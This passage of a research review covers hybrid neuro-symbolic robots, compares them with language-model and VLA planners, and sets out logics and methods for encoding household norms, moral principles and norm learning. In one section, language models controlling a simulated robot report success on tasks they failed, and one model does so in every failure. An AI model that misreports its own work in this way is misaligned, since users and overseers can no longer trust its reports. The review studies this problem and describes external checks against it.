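| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 94.5% | 5.5% | 90.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.5% | 10.0% | 97.8% | 6.0% |
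| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 99.0% | 62.5% | 95.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | not tested | 91.0% | not tested | 50.8% |

In ALFWorld, the system needed both constraints and search to complete tasks reliably. With the largest Qwen model, it completed 15.4% of tasks with neither, 32.3% with constraints alone, 29.2% with search alone and 95.5% with both. Constraints rule out impossible actions, but a series of possible actions can still fail to complete the task. In VirtualHome, where successful plans had at most eight actions, either constraints or search alone was enough to complete about 99% of tasks.

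About 2% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the scene description was wrong or incomplete. In one typical case, the vision-language model missed a fork that blended into the tabletop. Only 1% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the system had a usable description.

These scores depend on generous assumptions. The hybrid started with a description of what every action requires and does, and the benchmarks gave it goals in symbolic form. A spoken request from Ana would first need translating, which adds errors. The simulators also treat picking something up as a single command, so the tests leave out the physical movements that caused so much trouble in the Towers of Hanoi. In VirtualHome, Gemini-3-Flash on its own scored close to the hybrids.

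### When a language model does all the high-level reasoning

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot without a symbolic planner or a symbolic record of the world. In a simulated home, a language model received text about nearby objects and could call functions to look around, move, and grab and place objects. It had to keep track of everything else itself, using written notes and summaries of past tasks. The robot first put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. It then had to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them.

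| Model | Putting objects away | Swapping two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 runs | 100% of 16 runs |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 runs | 75.5% of 306 runs |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 runs | 66.2% of 320 runs |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 runs | 44.4% of 81 runs |

Claude succeeded in all 16 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 17%. It also took 30 to 150 seconds to answer each request. The researchers ran compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which may have lowered those models' scores.

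False reports of success would be a serious problem in a home. All three models that failed some runs reported success in at least some of those failures, and DeepSeek did so in all of them. Models sometimes refused to start a task because they treated it as already finished. The robot stored the false reports in its memory, where they could cause errors later. A hybrid can guard against false reports by comparing an action's expected effects with what its sensors detect, as DIARC does when an action ends. Shaji and colleagues recommend adding an external check of this kind.

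Their study did not test a hybrid on the same tasks, so it does not show that one would have done better. The robot got its information about objects straight from the simulator, which would have made the tasks easier for a hybrid too. All four language models date from 2025.

### Adding written steps to a VLA

Some researchers keep the VLA and add explicit structure around it. A VLA that keeps little record of past steps can skip or repeat stages of a task, according to *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The paper's remedy, a running summary in ordinary language, reduced skipped steps in simulation and on physical robots. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) describes a system that leaves movement to an existing VLA and handles planning and memory in separate software.

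*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed grammar to split an instruction into steps. For example, "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes pick up, place and close. The VLA receives the original instruction along with the current step. The software moves to the next step only when a small network classifies the current one as complete and a symbolic rule is also satisfied. For picking something up, the rule requires that the gripper has received a command to close and that its fingers are still apart, which suggests that an object is between them.

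Zhu and colleagues trained this system and an ordinary VLA on five demonstrations per task. On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-step tasks, the added structure raised success from 29.3% to 42.0%. On a physical arm, it raised success from 40% to 60% over 100 trials per system. These scores are low partly because there was so little training data.

Tracking the steps during a task accounted for little of the gain. In a larger test on LIBERO-Long, the full system scored 40.6%, compared with 38.0% without the step tracker and 28.2% without a stage of practice in simulation. But the steps also helped that practice work. The structured system succeeded in 195 of 640 practice attempts and could learn from those successes, while an ordinary VLA succeeded in none. On the physical arm, success rose by 20 percentage points on simple picking tasks. These tasks have almost no steps to track, so that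 gain probably came from training or chance.

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for handling surgical instruments. A graph records which steps depend on which, and cameras check whether each step has worked. The researchers have so far tested only how the robot finds the right place for an object, not the complete system with the graph and checks. On a physical robot, a VLA completed 25 of 25 trials when a coloured ring in the camera image marked the relevant spot, and 20 of 25 without the ring. The five failures are unsurprising, because the instruction identified the destination only as "highlighted".

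### The newest robots on long and physical tasks

The VLAs in these comparisons are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026. In November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable VLA according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), its success rate was 30–100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task.

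Humanoid robots running the model also worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They took loose parts from bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, with 96% success. Infobae does not specify whether this figure refers to parts or whole trays. If it refers to parts, a ten-part tray would be fully correct only about 66% of the time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, expects the remaining 4% to be hard to eliminate. The model runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command.

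Gemini Robotics 2.5 uses a reasoning model to follow the workflow and a separate model to control the arms and hands, rather than a single network from camera to motor. This division of labour resembles a hybrid robot's, but a neural network does the planning.

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, reports that its newer model π0.7 matches the speed and robustness of its earlier specialised models and can recombine learned skills to solve new tasks. A memory system the company announced in March 2026 lets its VLAs carry out complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. These results make π0's 34% a poor guide to current VLAs, but they do not show how a current VLA would compare with a hybrid, because the company did not test hybrids on the same tasks.

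### Do larger models make hand-built structure unnecessary?

One objection to hybrids is that engineers are building by hand what larger models will soon do on their own. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, although they did not test robots. They examined systems in which a network turns an image or text into symbols and a fixed program computes the answer from them. Engineers traditionally train the network for each task, but Stein and colleagues prompted large general-purpose models to produce the symbols, with no extra training.

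The largest general models beat the specially trained networks at working out family relationships from a story and at answering questions about pictures of simple shapes. They still did worse at adding handwritten digits and identifying leaves, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

Another drawback of special training was that the network received feedback only on the final answer, so it could learn incorrect symbols that happened to lead to the right one. In one task, the program identified a plant from the edge, shape and texture of its leaf. The researchers asked people to check cases in which the trained network had led to the right plant and a general model had not. People disagreed with the trained network about the leaf's edge in 59% of these cases and about its shape in 60%. A robot trained this way could have a predicate called "clean" that does not track whether a mug is clean.

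However, Stein and colleagues object only to special training and want to keep the symbolic program's explicit rules. When Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the symbols and a program did the reasoning, accuracy held up as the questions became more complex. The model was less accurate when it did the reasoning itself in words.

A more direct challenge comes from *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026), in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot arm without being trained for the tasks. All 16 tasks required memory, for example to keep track of a cube under a container that moved. The model received images from the whole attempt along with its own earlier answers. At each step, it chose where to move the gripper next and whether to open or close it.

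GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot directly, succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts. The best specially trained system on the public leaderboard scored 60.8%. Another system, in which GPT-6 Astra planned the steps and a trained VLA carried them out, scored 79.1%. Direct control worked better here than planning alone, perhaps because the VLA was the weaker part. Jedlicki and colleagues caution that the systems differed in several ways, and that they refined their own set-up on the test episodes.

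The experiment still used conventional software, an ordinary motion planner, to move the arm to each position. The model was also slow, taking 18 seconds per decision. Each attempt needed nine or ten decisions, so the average wait was nearly three minutes per attempt. The simulator paused while the model decided, but a real mug would keep sliding towards the edge of the table.

The model's mistakes suggest that explicit symbols could still help check whether a task is complete. In 25 of the 63 failures, the model declared the task complete too early. Most of these were in a task where the robot had to push a cube to a target and finish with its gripper open. The model stopped with the gripper closed, sometimes still holding a stick. If the goal had included the predicate gripper-open, a simple program could have caught the error, but someone would have had to write that condition.

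Hybrids also have an advantage in size and speed for now. In Albinhassan and colleagues' tests, the hybrid with a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed Gemini-3-Flash acting alone on both household benchmarks. This matters for a robot that has to work without a fast connection to a data centre. Even if the largest models become fast and cheap, people may still want explicit rules to check whether a robot complies with their norms.

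## How can moral and social norms be written so that a robot can reason with them?

The robot's operators allow it to give Ben's mug to Ana, so someone has to write a norm against this separately, in a form that a program can apply to a plan. Logicians were working on this problem long before anyone built household robots, and found it harder than it looks.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

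Deontic logic adds operators for norms to ordinary logic. O return(mug3) means that the robot ought to return mug3, and P take(mug3) means that it may take mug3. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. The sign ¬ means "not", so O ¬take(mug3) means that the robot must not take mug3.

A robot can break a norm but not a physical constraint. For example, it can't pick up another mug if its only hand is full. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) treats this as the main difference between norms and other constraints. The formula O ¬take(mug3) means that the robot is obliged not to take mug3. If the robot takes it anyway, take(mug3) is also true, and the two formulas describe a violation rather than a contradiction. A useful logic of norms therefore has to support sound reasoning even after the robot has broken a norm.

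Under the simplest definition of permission, a robot may do anything that no norm prohibits. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, call this weak permission. A strong permission comes from a rule that explicitly allows the action, usually as an exception to a prohibition. The difference matters in an open world. If a visitor leaves a handbag on the counter and nobody has written a norm about handbags, the robot has weak permission to open it but no strong permission.

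### Why ordinary if-then rules fail

Suppose an engineer writes two ordinary rules: if a mug belongs to someone else, the robot must not take it, and if the owner consents, the robot may take it. When the owner consents, both rules apply and contradict each other. The engineer can add "and the owner has not consented" to the prohibition. But there will be other exceptions, such as when the mug is about to fall off the counter, and the engineer has to rewrite the prohibition for each one.

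Obligations can also conflict. For example, the robot may have to serve Ana's coffee in a clean mug when the only clean mug left is Ben's. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) point out in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* that in standard deontic logic, such a conflict implies that everything is obligatory, including pouring the coffee on the floor. Logicians call this normative explosion. Weakening some of the logic's basic principles can prevent it, but the robot still needs a way to decide which norm to follow.

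Duties that arise after a breach cause a third kind of trouble. Chisholm described the classic puzzle in 1963. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives a version about a manager:

- The manager ought to review the budget.
- If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval.
- If she does not review it, she ought not to submit it.

Suppose she does not review the budget. People easily conclude that she has broken one rule and should now at least not submit it. In the usual translation into standard deontic logic, however, the first two sentences imply that she ought to submit it, while the third implies that she ought not to. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists solutions proposed over half a century, including separate time points for the obligations and separate operators for conditional duties.

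A robot's rules need to distinguish exceptions, which remove a duty, from breaches, which leave the duty in place and add another. Letting the more specific rule win works for exceptions but can fail for breaches. In another example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, one ought not to kill the dog Fido, but if Fido is attacking a child, one ought to kill him. Here the specific rule is an exception and should win. The same paper also discusses the much-debated norms that one ought not to kill and that, if one does kill, one ought to do it gently. The second norm is more specific, but if it cancelled the first, a gentle killer would have done nothing wrong, which is absurd. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that preferring specific rules can cause this problem with violations.

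### Ben's mug in defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic makes this distinction. Its rules are defeasible, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger applicable rule overrides it. Three norms about mugs fit into two rules and a priority:

```
ownership:  belongs-to-other(m)  ⇒O  ¬take(m) ⊗ return(m)
consent:    owner-consents(m)    ⇒P  take(m)
priority:   consent > ownership
```

The arrow ⇒O means "normally creates an obligation", and ⇒P means "normally creates a permission". The compensatory operator ⊗ links two obligations. The one on its left applies first, and if the robot violates it, the one on its right applies to make up for the violation. The ownership rule therefore requires the robot not to take another person's mug and, if it wrongly does so, to return it.

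To reach a verdict, a program finds the rules whose conditions match the facts. In a rule base this small, a rule's conclusion stands if no conflicting rule applies, or if the rule has priority over the conflicting one.

Suppose first that the mug belongs to Ben and he has not mentioned it. The only fact is belongs-to-other(mug3). The ownership rule applies and the consent rule does not, so the program derives O ¬take(mug3). A plan that includes pick-up(mug3, counter) would violate a norm.

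Now suppose Ben has agreed, which adds the fact owner-consents(mug3). Both rules apply and they conflict, but the consent rule has priority, so the program derives P take(mug3) and no prohibition. If the robot then takes the mug, it violates no rule, and the duty to return the mug never comes into force.

Finally, suppose the robot has taken the mug without Ben's consent. The facts are belongs-to-other(mug3) and take(mug3). The ownership rule applies and nothing overrides it, so O ¬take(mug3) holds. Since take(mug3) violates this obligation, the program moves past the ⊗ and derives O return(mug3).

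Small changes to the rules would produce different behaviour:

- Without the priority, the two rules would block each other whenever Ben consented. The robot would have only weak permission to take the mug, so a cautious robot that waits for explicit permission would leave it alone.
- If the consent rule used ⇒O, Ben's consent would oblige the robot to take his mug. Governatori and colleagues make the same point about a sign that allows U-turns, which should not force every driver to turn round.
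- If the duty to return were a separate rule, take(m) ⇒O return(m), the robot would have to return even a mug that Ben had given to Ana. In Governatori's example from privacy law, such a rule would require an organisation to destroy data that it had collected legally.

The compensatory operator also affects whether the robot has complied overall. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a contract under which a customer must pay within seven days, or else pay with 5% interest, or else with 10%. A customer who pays late with 10% interest has still complied with the contract, though less well than one who paid on time. If the three duties were separate rules, the same customer would have broken two of them. Ben may well feel that getting his mug back does not settle the matter, so a designer has to decide which description is right.

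Governatori and colleagues show that the time this kind of reasoning takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule base. *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) runs the logic in answer set programming, which NeSyC also used. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses defeasible deontic logic to constrain a simulated robot arm.

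The mug rules don't mention time, though. If the robot takes the mug on Monday and Ben consents on Tuesday, the program derives that taking it was permitted and no longer derives a violation on Monday. The duty to return the mug also has no deadline.

### Norms over a whole course of action

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such things. It describes a sequence of states instead of a single one. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and *a* U *b* means that *a* stays true until *b* becomes true. A norm about borrowing could be:

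G (borrowed(mug3) → F returned(mug3))

In words, whenever the robot has borrowed Ben's mug, it returns the mug at that moment or later. A plan that ends with the mug in the dishwasher breaks this rule, even if every step was harmless.

The formula is still too lenient while the robot is running, because the robot could always return the mug tomorrow. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan handle deadlines by writing a formula for the violation. If the robot has to return the mug before dinner, the violation is F (borrowed(mug3) ∧ (¬returned(mug3) U dinner)). This is true if, at some point, the robot has borrowed the mug and doesn't return it before dinner starts. A program can check this as soon as dinner starts.

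They describe violations partly because Governatori argues that LTL is a poor language for norms themselves. He imagines a privacy law with three provisions. Collecting personal data is forbidden without a court order. Destroying illegally collected data before looking at it makes up for collecting it. Collecting medical data is forbidden unless the organisation is permitted to collect personal data.

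If an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical data, then destroys the personal data unread, it has made up for collecting the personal data. But it never had permission to collect that data, so it had no right to collect the medical data either. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed with this conclusion.

In a natural LTL translation, the same organisation counts as complying with the law. LTL has no operator for permission, so Governatori tries the closest candidate, F, and translates "is permitted to collect personal data" as "collects personal data at some point". This formula is true because the organisation did collect personal data, whether or not it was allowed to, so collecting medical data then appears to be permitted as well.

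Governatori acknowledges that this shows only that one translation fails. A person could work out in advance which sequences of actions are legal and write LTL formulas that match them, but would then have already done the legal reasoning. Temporal logic is better suited to checking a plan once someone has decided what counts as a violation.

### Choosing the least bad plan

When the robot cannot obey every norm, a formula that is simply true or false gives it little guidance, because every plan fails. Kasenberg and Scheutz's solution is to give each norm a weight and choose the plan with the lowest total cost of violations. They tested it on a simulated robot vacuum cleaner with four norms:

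| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them get injured | 40,000 |

The software converts each LTL formula into an automaton, a small program that keeps track of whether the norm is still satisfied. At every time step, the planner can either keep a norm or suspend it. A suspended norm's automaton stays where it is for that step, as if the step had not happened, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The cost of a plan is

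cost = Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step *t*)

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so later violations count a little less. Because the planner also knows how likely each event is, it can choose the course of action with the lowest expected cost.

In one test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning norm three times, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97 with γ = 0.99. Vacuuming the puddle carries a penalty of 200, so the robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if there is anything to clean.

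A harder case involves broken glass on the floor while a person in the next room is on the phone. The robot has two reasonable plans:

- **Warn the person and leave the glass.** Reaching the person takes one step, and there is an 80% chance that they are still talking by then. The interruption has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The floor then stays dirty forever, which costs 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total is 103.96.
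- **Vacuum up the glass.** This damages the robot, at a cost of 200.

The robot interrupts the call. The next table shows how its choice changes with the values in Kasenberg and Scheutz's formula. The first row uses their values, and the other rows use different ones.

| Values | Warn and leave the glass | Vacuum up the glass | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 103.96 | 200 | Warn |
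| Weight of interrupting raised from 5 to 130 | 202.96 | 200 | Vacuum |
| Weight of damage lowered from 200 to 100 | 103.96 | 100 | Vacuum |
| γ raised from 0.99 to 0.995 | 203.98 | 200 | Vacuum |

The last row is the most worrying because raising the discount factor by half a percentage point doubles the penalty for a permanently dirty floor and reverses the decision, yet designers usually choose this factor for mathematical convenience, here to keep the total penalty finite. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

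Their planner requires the probability of every outcome, and the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. They tested the method only in four small simulated scenarios. Neufeld and colleagues add that the method does not cover permissions or duties that arise after a breach.

Neufeld and colleagues' method covers both, and designers only have to rank the norms. An algorithm then computes penalties large enough to enforce the ranking in a given environment, and the agent learns through reinforcement learning. In their test, a simulated merchant had to reach a market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market crossed one such area. The merchant crossed it and then avoided another, although that meant collecting fewer goods to sell.

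The algorithm set the penalty for missing the deadline at 15.5 and the penalty for entering a dangerous area at 57.5. The deadline norm was more important but got the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already had a reason to go to the market, where it earned rewards for its goods. The size of such a penalty therefore does not show how important the norm is. Computing the two penalties for a very small map took about two and a half hours on one processor core.

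A strict ranking also has a moral drawback. If preventing injuries always comes before avoiding damage, the robot should wreck itself to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk of scratching someone. Weights let the robot give such a small risk little importance, but then enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one.

### Testing an action against moral principles

The norms discussed so far are specific rules about mugs, floors and phone calls. Some researchers have instead formalised general moral theories, which a robot could use to work out whether an action is acceptable when no specific rule applies.

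Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, write norms in modal logic, which can express possibility and necessity. They evaluate "action plans", each of which is a single action together with the agent's reasons for it, rather than the sequence of operators that makes up a robot's plan. The formula C(*a*) ⇒ₐ A(*a*) means that agent *a* takes the reasons C to justify the action A. An action plan must pass three tests to be acceptable.

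The generalisation test, also known as universalisability, is based on Kant's ethics:

◇ₐ P ( ∀*x* (C(*x*) ⇒ₓ A(*x*)) ∧ C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*) )

Here ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that", and P means "it is possible that", not "it is permitted that". The formula means that the agent can rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act this way, while the agent's own reasons still hold and the agent acts on them.

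Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop display because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would improve their security, and the thief could no longer get away with it. One of the reasons would then be false, so the action plan fails the test. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip just to arrive sooner may fail in the same way, because other drivers would start to ignore sirens if every ambulance driver did this.

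Under the utility test, the agent must be able to rationally believe that no other available action would produce more total expected benefit, counting only actions that pass the other two tests. The result can depend on local custom. For example, pulling out into traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where nobody expects it but may be acceptable where other drivers make room.

The autonomy test rules out interfering with other people's ethical action plans without their informed consent. An agent does not interfere if it can rationally believe that its action and the other person's could happen together, or that the reasons for them could not both hold. For example, a pedestrian plans to cross the road if no car is coming, and a bystander pulls them back because a car is coming. The two actions could not happen together, but the reasons for them could not both hold either, so the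 bystander has not violated the pedestrian's autonomy.

Kim and colleagues want to keep moral principles separate from facts. The logic determines which statement must be true, and observation or machine learning determines whether it is. In the watch example, a researcher could ask shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. Their answers would be evidence about shops, but the principle does not depend on how many people steal.

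The result still depends heavily on how someone states the reasons. Kim and colleagues require them to be the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action, and they admit that a thief's real reasons would be more complicated than the two in their example. A robot's designer could make an action pass by describing the robot's reasons so narrowly that few others would share them.

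The autonomy test also ignores probabilities. In another example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. Braking passes the test because a rear-end collision is not certain, and not braking fails because it would clearly harm the pedestrian. The result would be the same whether the chance of a rear-end collision was 1% or 90%. The utility test could take those odds into account, but it only helps when more than one option passes the other tests.

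### One lie, two principles

Lindner and Bentzen's hybrid ethical reasoning agents (HERA) apply several moral principles to the same description of a situation. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, call this description a causal agency model. It lists the available actions and their consequences, what causes what, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each outcome is. One event counts as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

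One of their examples is a care robot that is trying to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise. It considers telling him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. This is a lie, but it would work. The model contains this chain:

lie → false belief (−1) → motivation → exercise → health (+5)

If Mr. Smith does not exercise, he stays unhealthy, which has a value of −5.

The utilitarian principle permits the action with the highest total value. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying scores −5, so lying is the only permitted action and the robot must lie.

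The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. Lindner and colleagues break it down into five conditions:

| Condition | The lie to Mr. Smith | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | The model gives lying itself no negative value | Yes |
| The agent does not intend anything bad | The robot does not intend the false belief for its own sake | Yes |
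| The agent intends something good | The robot intends Mr. Smith to be healthy | Yes |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | Without the false belief, Mr. Smith would not exercise | No |
| The good outweighs the bad | 5 − 1 = 4, which is above zero | Yes |

One condition fails, so the principle forbids the lie. The two principles give different verdicts from the same facts and values. The utilitarian verdict depends only on the total, while the double effect verdict also depends on how the good result comes about.

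Another principle in HERA permits any action unless an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. It permits both lying and not lying to Mr. Smith, because lying is better for his health and not lying is better for the truth of his beliefs. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds Kant's requirement to treat people as ends and not merely as means.

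The definition of a cause can lead to odd verdicts. In another dilemma, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard. HERA's version of double effect permits this, though one might expect the principle to forbid it. The person would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing them overboard does not count as a cause of their death. Lindner and colleagues refer to more elaborate definitions of causation but do not use them.

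*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that a person must build the causal models in advance and that the robot cannot revise them when circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the first problem. Their extended version lets a robot be uncertain about how good or bad an outcome is and update its estimate, but in 2017 it could not handle uncertainty about causes in this way. In Ana's kitchen, the robot would need a new model for almost every request.

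### Who chooses the theory and the numbers?

The main objection to all these methods is that a program applies moral choices it cannot justify. Someone decided that consent has priority over ownership, that damage to the robot counts 40 times as much as an interruption, and that a false belief has a value of −1. If that value were −11, the utilitarian principle would forbid the lie too. Kim and colleagues explain why they find their principles reasonable, but state that they do not try to defend that choice.

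Using several theories only postpones the choice between them. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the robot could hesitate and ask a person when HERA's principles disagree. That is sensible for a lie about the junkyard, but there may be no time to ask when a child is about to step on broken glass.

Another proposal is to choose between options by a vote that treats each ethical theory as a voter. *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) reports that Marcus Pivato discussed this idea at a November 2026 tutorial in Manchester, including a version that converts each theory's ranking of the options into points. Someone would still have to choose the voting method, decide which theories to include, and decide whether two versions of utilitarianism should count as one theory or two.

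The usual reply is that every robot embodies such choices, and that people can at least inspect and contest the explicit ones. A robot that learns only from examples also makes trade-offs, which depend on the data and rewards its designers chose. Kim and colleagues argue that such data cannot settle moral questions, because people's behaviour includes their prejudices, and what people do does not show what they should do. Designers therefore need some principle for judging the data.

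A program with explicit rules can also show how it reached a verdict. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes software that explains whether a plan is permissible under various moral principles. If HERA rejects the lie, it can report which condition of double effect failed, and Mr. Smith's family can argue about that condition.

The reply is more convincing for rules than for numbers. Ben can read the consent rule and object that agreeing once should not count as agreeing forever. He would learn much less from reading that a penalty is 57.5 or that γ is 0.99. To contest either number, he would need to see how changing it would affect what the robot does.

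## Where do the robot's norms come from?

An engineer could write the rules about Ben's mug by hand because there were only two. A robot in a real home needs many more, and they differ from one household to the next. People can also teach rules in conversation, label examples for a program to generalise from, extract rules from records of past behaviour, or have a language model draft them. These methods take different amounts of work and lead to different kinds of errors.

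### Rules written by experts

Writing rules by hand is the most direct way to give a robot norms, because an expert decides what each rule should cover and an engineer encodes it, but it takes a lot of work. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, cite an estimate that adapting a self-driving car's rule book to one place takes nearly 200 rules, arranged in several orders of priority. The researchers who made that estimate also wanted a nationwide public consultation on the rules.

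Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated care robot has only two rules. It must not disobey the resident, and it must tell a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder to take medicine but doesn't take the medicine. Even these two rules conflict if the resident tells the robot to keep quiet about a missed dose.

### Rules taught in conversation

Ben may prefer to tell the robot about his mug himself. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns from such remarks. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" A person would understand three things from this:

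- The mug belongs to Casey.
- The robot must not pick up this mug.
- The reason is that it belongs to Casey, so the same goes for Casey's other things.

The system stores ownership as a probability for each object and person. It keeps prohibitions on single objects in a list, and it writes general rules in a short form:

```
forbid pickUp if ownedBy casey
```

If the robot is 75% sure that a mug is Casey's, the rule applies to that mug with a value of 0.75. The robot obeys the rule when the value is above a threshold that the user sets.

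People often leave out part of the rule they mean. "Don't touch my stuff" may mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it rarely means "don't touch anyone's stuff". The software therefore adds conditions to a spoken rule that contradicts earlier permissions, but it does not broaden the rule.

The robot can also learn from corrections about single objects. Suppose it believes that nobody owns a block, and someone forbids it to throw the block away. Either the block has an owner or the robot's rules are incomplete. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with its rules, the software looks for a new rule. Otherwise, it assumes that the block has an owner.

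Tan and colleagues tested their system in a simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three hidden rules. When the system knew who owned what and received permissions for half the blocks, its learned rules were 94.5% accurate. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 78.7%, compared with 58.3% for assuming that everything is allowed. When information was scarce or uncertain, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the hidden ones, even where they produced correct answers.

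A demonstration on a physical Baxter robot exposed another weakness. The robot refused to throw away an object because it belonged to someone else. The person giving the order then claimed to be the only owner, and the robot threw the object away. In a shared kitchen, Ana could get Ben's mug by claiming to be its only owner.

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, address a different problem, which is that people talk about what is common as well as what is right. Everyone in the flat may leave dirty mugs on the counter, though nobody thinks they should. Their system therefore stores the two separately. It records eating on a bus like this:

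```
context:     bus
behaviour:   eating
evaluation:  omissible
prevalence:  rarely
```

An action is "omissible" if a person need not do it. "People never eat on the bus" affects only the prevalence, while "You should not eat on the bus" affects only the evaluation.

When speakers disagree, the system combines their statements with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of weighing evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose Ben says that nobody may use his mug, and the robot puts a weight of 0.8 on "impermissible" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Ana says that anyone may use it, and the robot puts 0.6 on "permissible" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The method multiplies the weights, discards the contradictory combination (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), and divides the rest by 1 − 0.48 = 0.52:

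| Conclusion | Calculation | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| Impermissible | 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Permissible | 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Uncommitted | 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.52 | 0.15 |

The robot leans towards the prohibition while keeping a record of the disagreement. But the result depends on the starting weights, and the theory does not establish that Ben's word should count for more when the mug is his.

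The norms of a robot taught this way are also only as good as those of its teachers. Olson argues in later work that systems which learn norms purely from evidence about people will learn good ones only if they happen to receive good inputs. Olson proposes giving them moral guard rails, basic norms that no amount of testimony can change, and someone would have to write those norms by hand.

### Rules induced from labelled cases

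A teacher who cannot state a general rule may still be able to judge individual cases. Inductive logic programming looks for a rule that explains such judgements. Given background knowledge *B*, it searches for a hypothesis *H* such that *B* and *H* together imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, apply this method to an imagined robot in a care home. A resident named Carla asks it to fetch insulin from another resident, Dave. The robot asks its human teacher, who points out that Dave may be diabetic and need the insulin himself. The program learns from six labelled cases, in all of which the person has insulin:

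| Case | Robot knows the person is not diabetic | Teacher's label for taking the insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, time 1 | No | Unethical |
| Person 1, time 5 | Yes | Not unethical |
| Person 2, time 2 | Yes | Not unethical |
| Person 2, time 7 | No | Unethical |
| Person 4, time 3 | Yes | Not unethical |
| Person 5, time 4 | No | Unethical |

For each unethical case, the program builds a detailed rule that fits it. It then replaces the particular people and times with variables and keeps the simplest rule that covers the cases:

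```
unethical(take-insulin-from, P, T) if
    person(P), time(T), not not-diabetic(P, T)
```

The double negative matters because, in this kind of logic, "not" in front of a condition means that the robot cannot establish that the condition holds. Taking the insulin is therefore unethical unless the robot can establish that the person is not diabetic, which is a sensible default.

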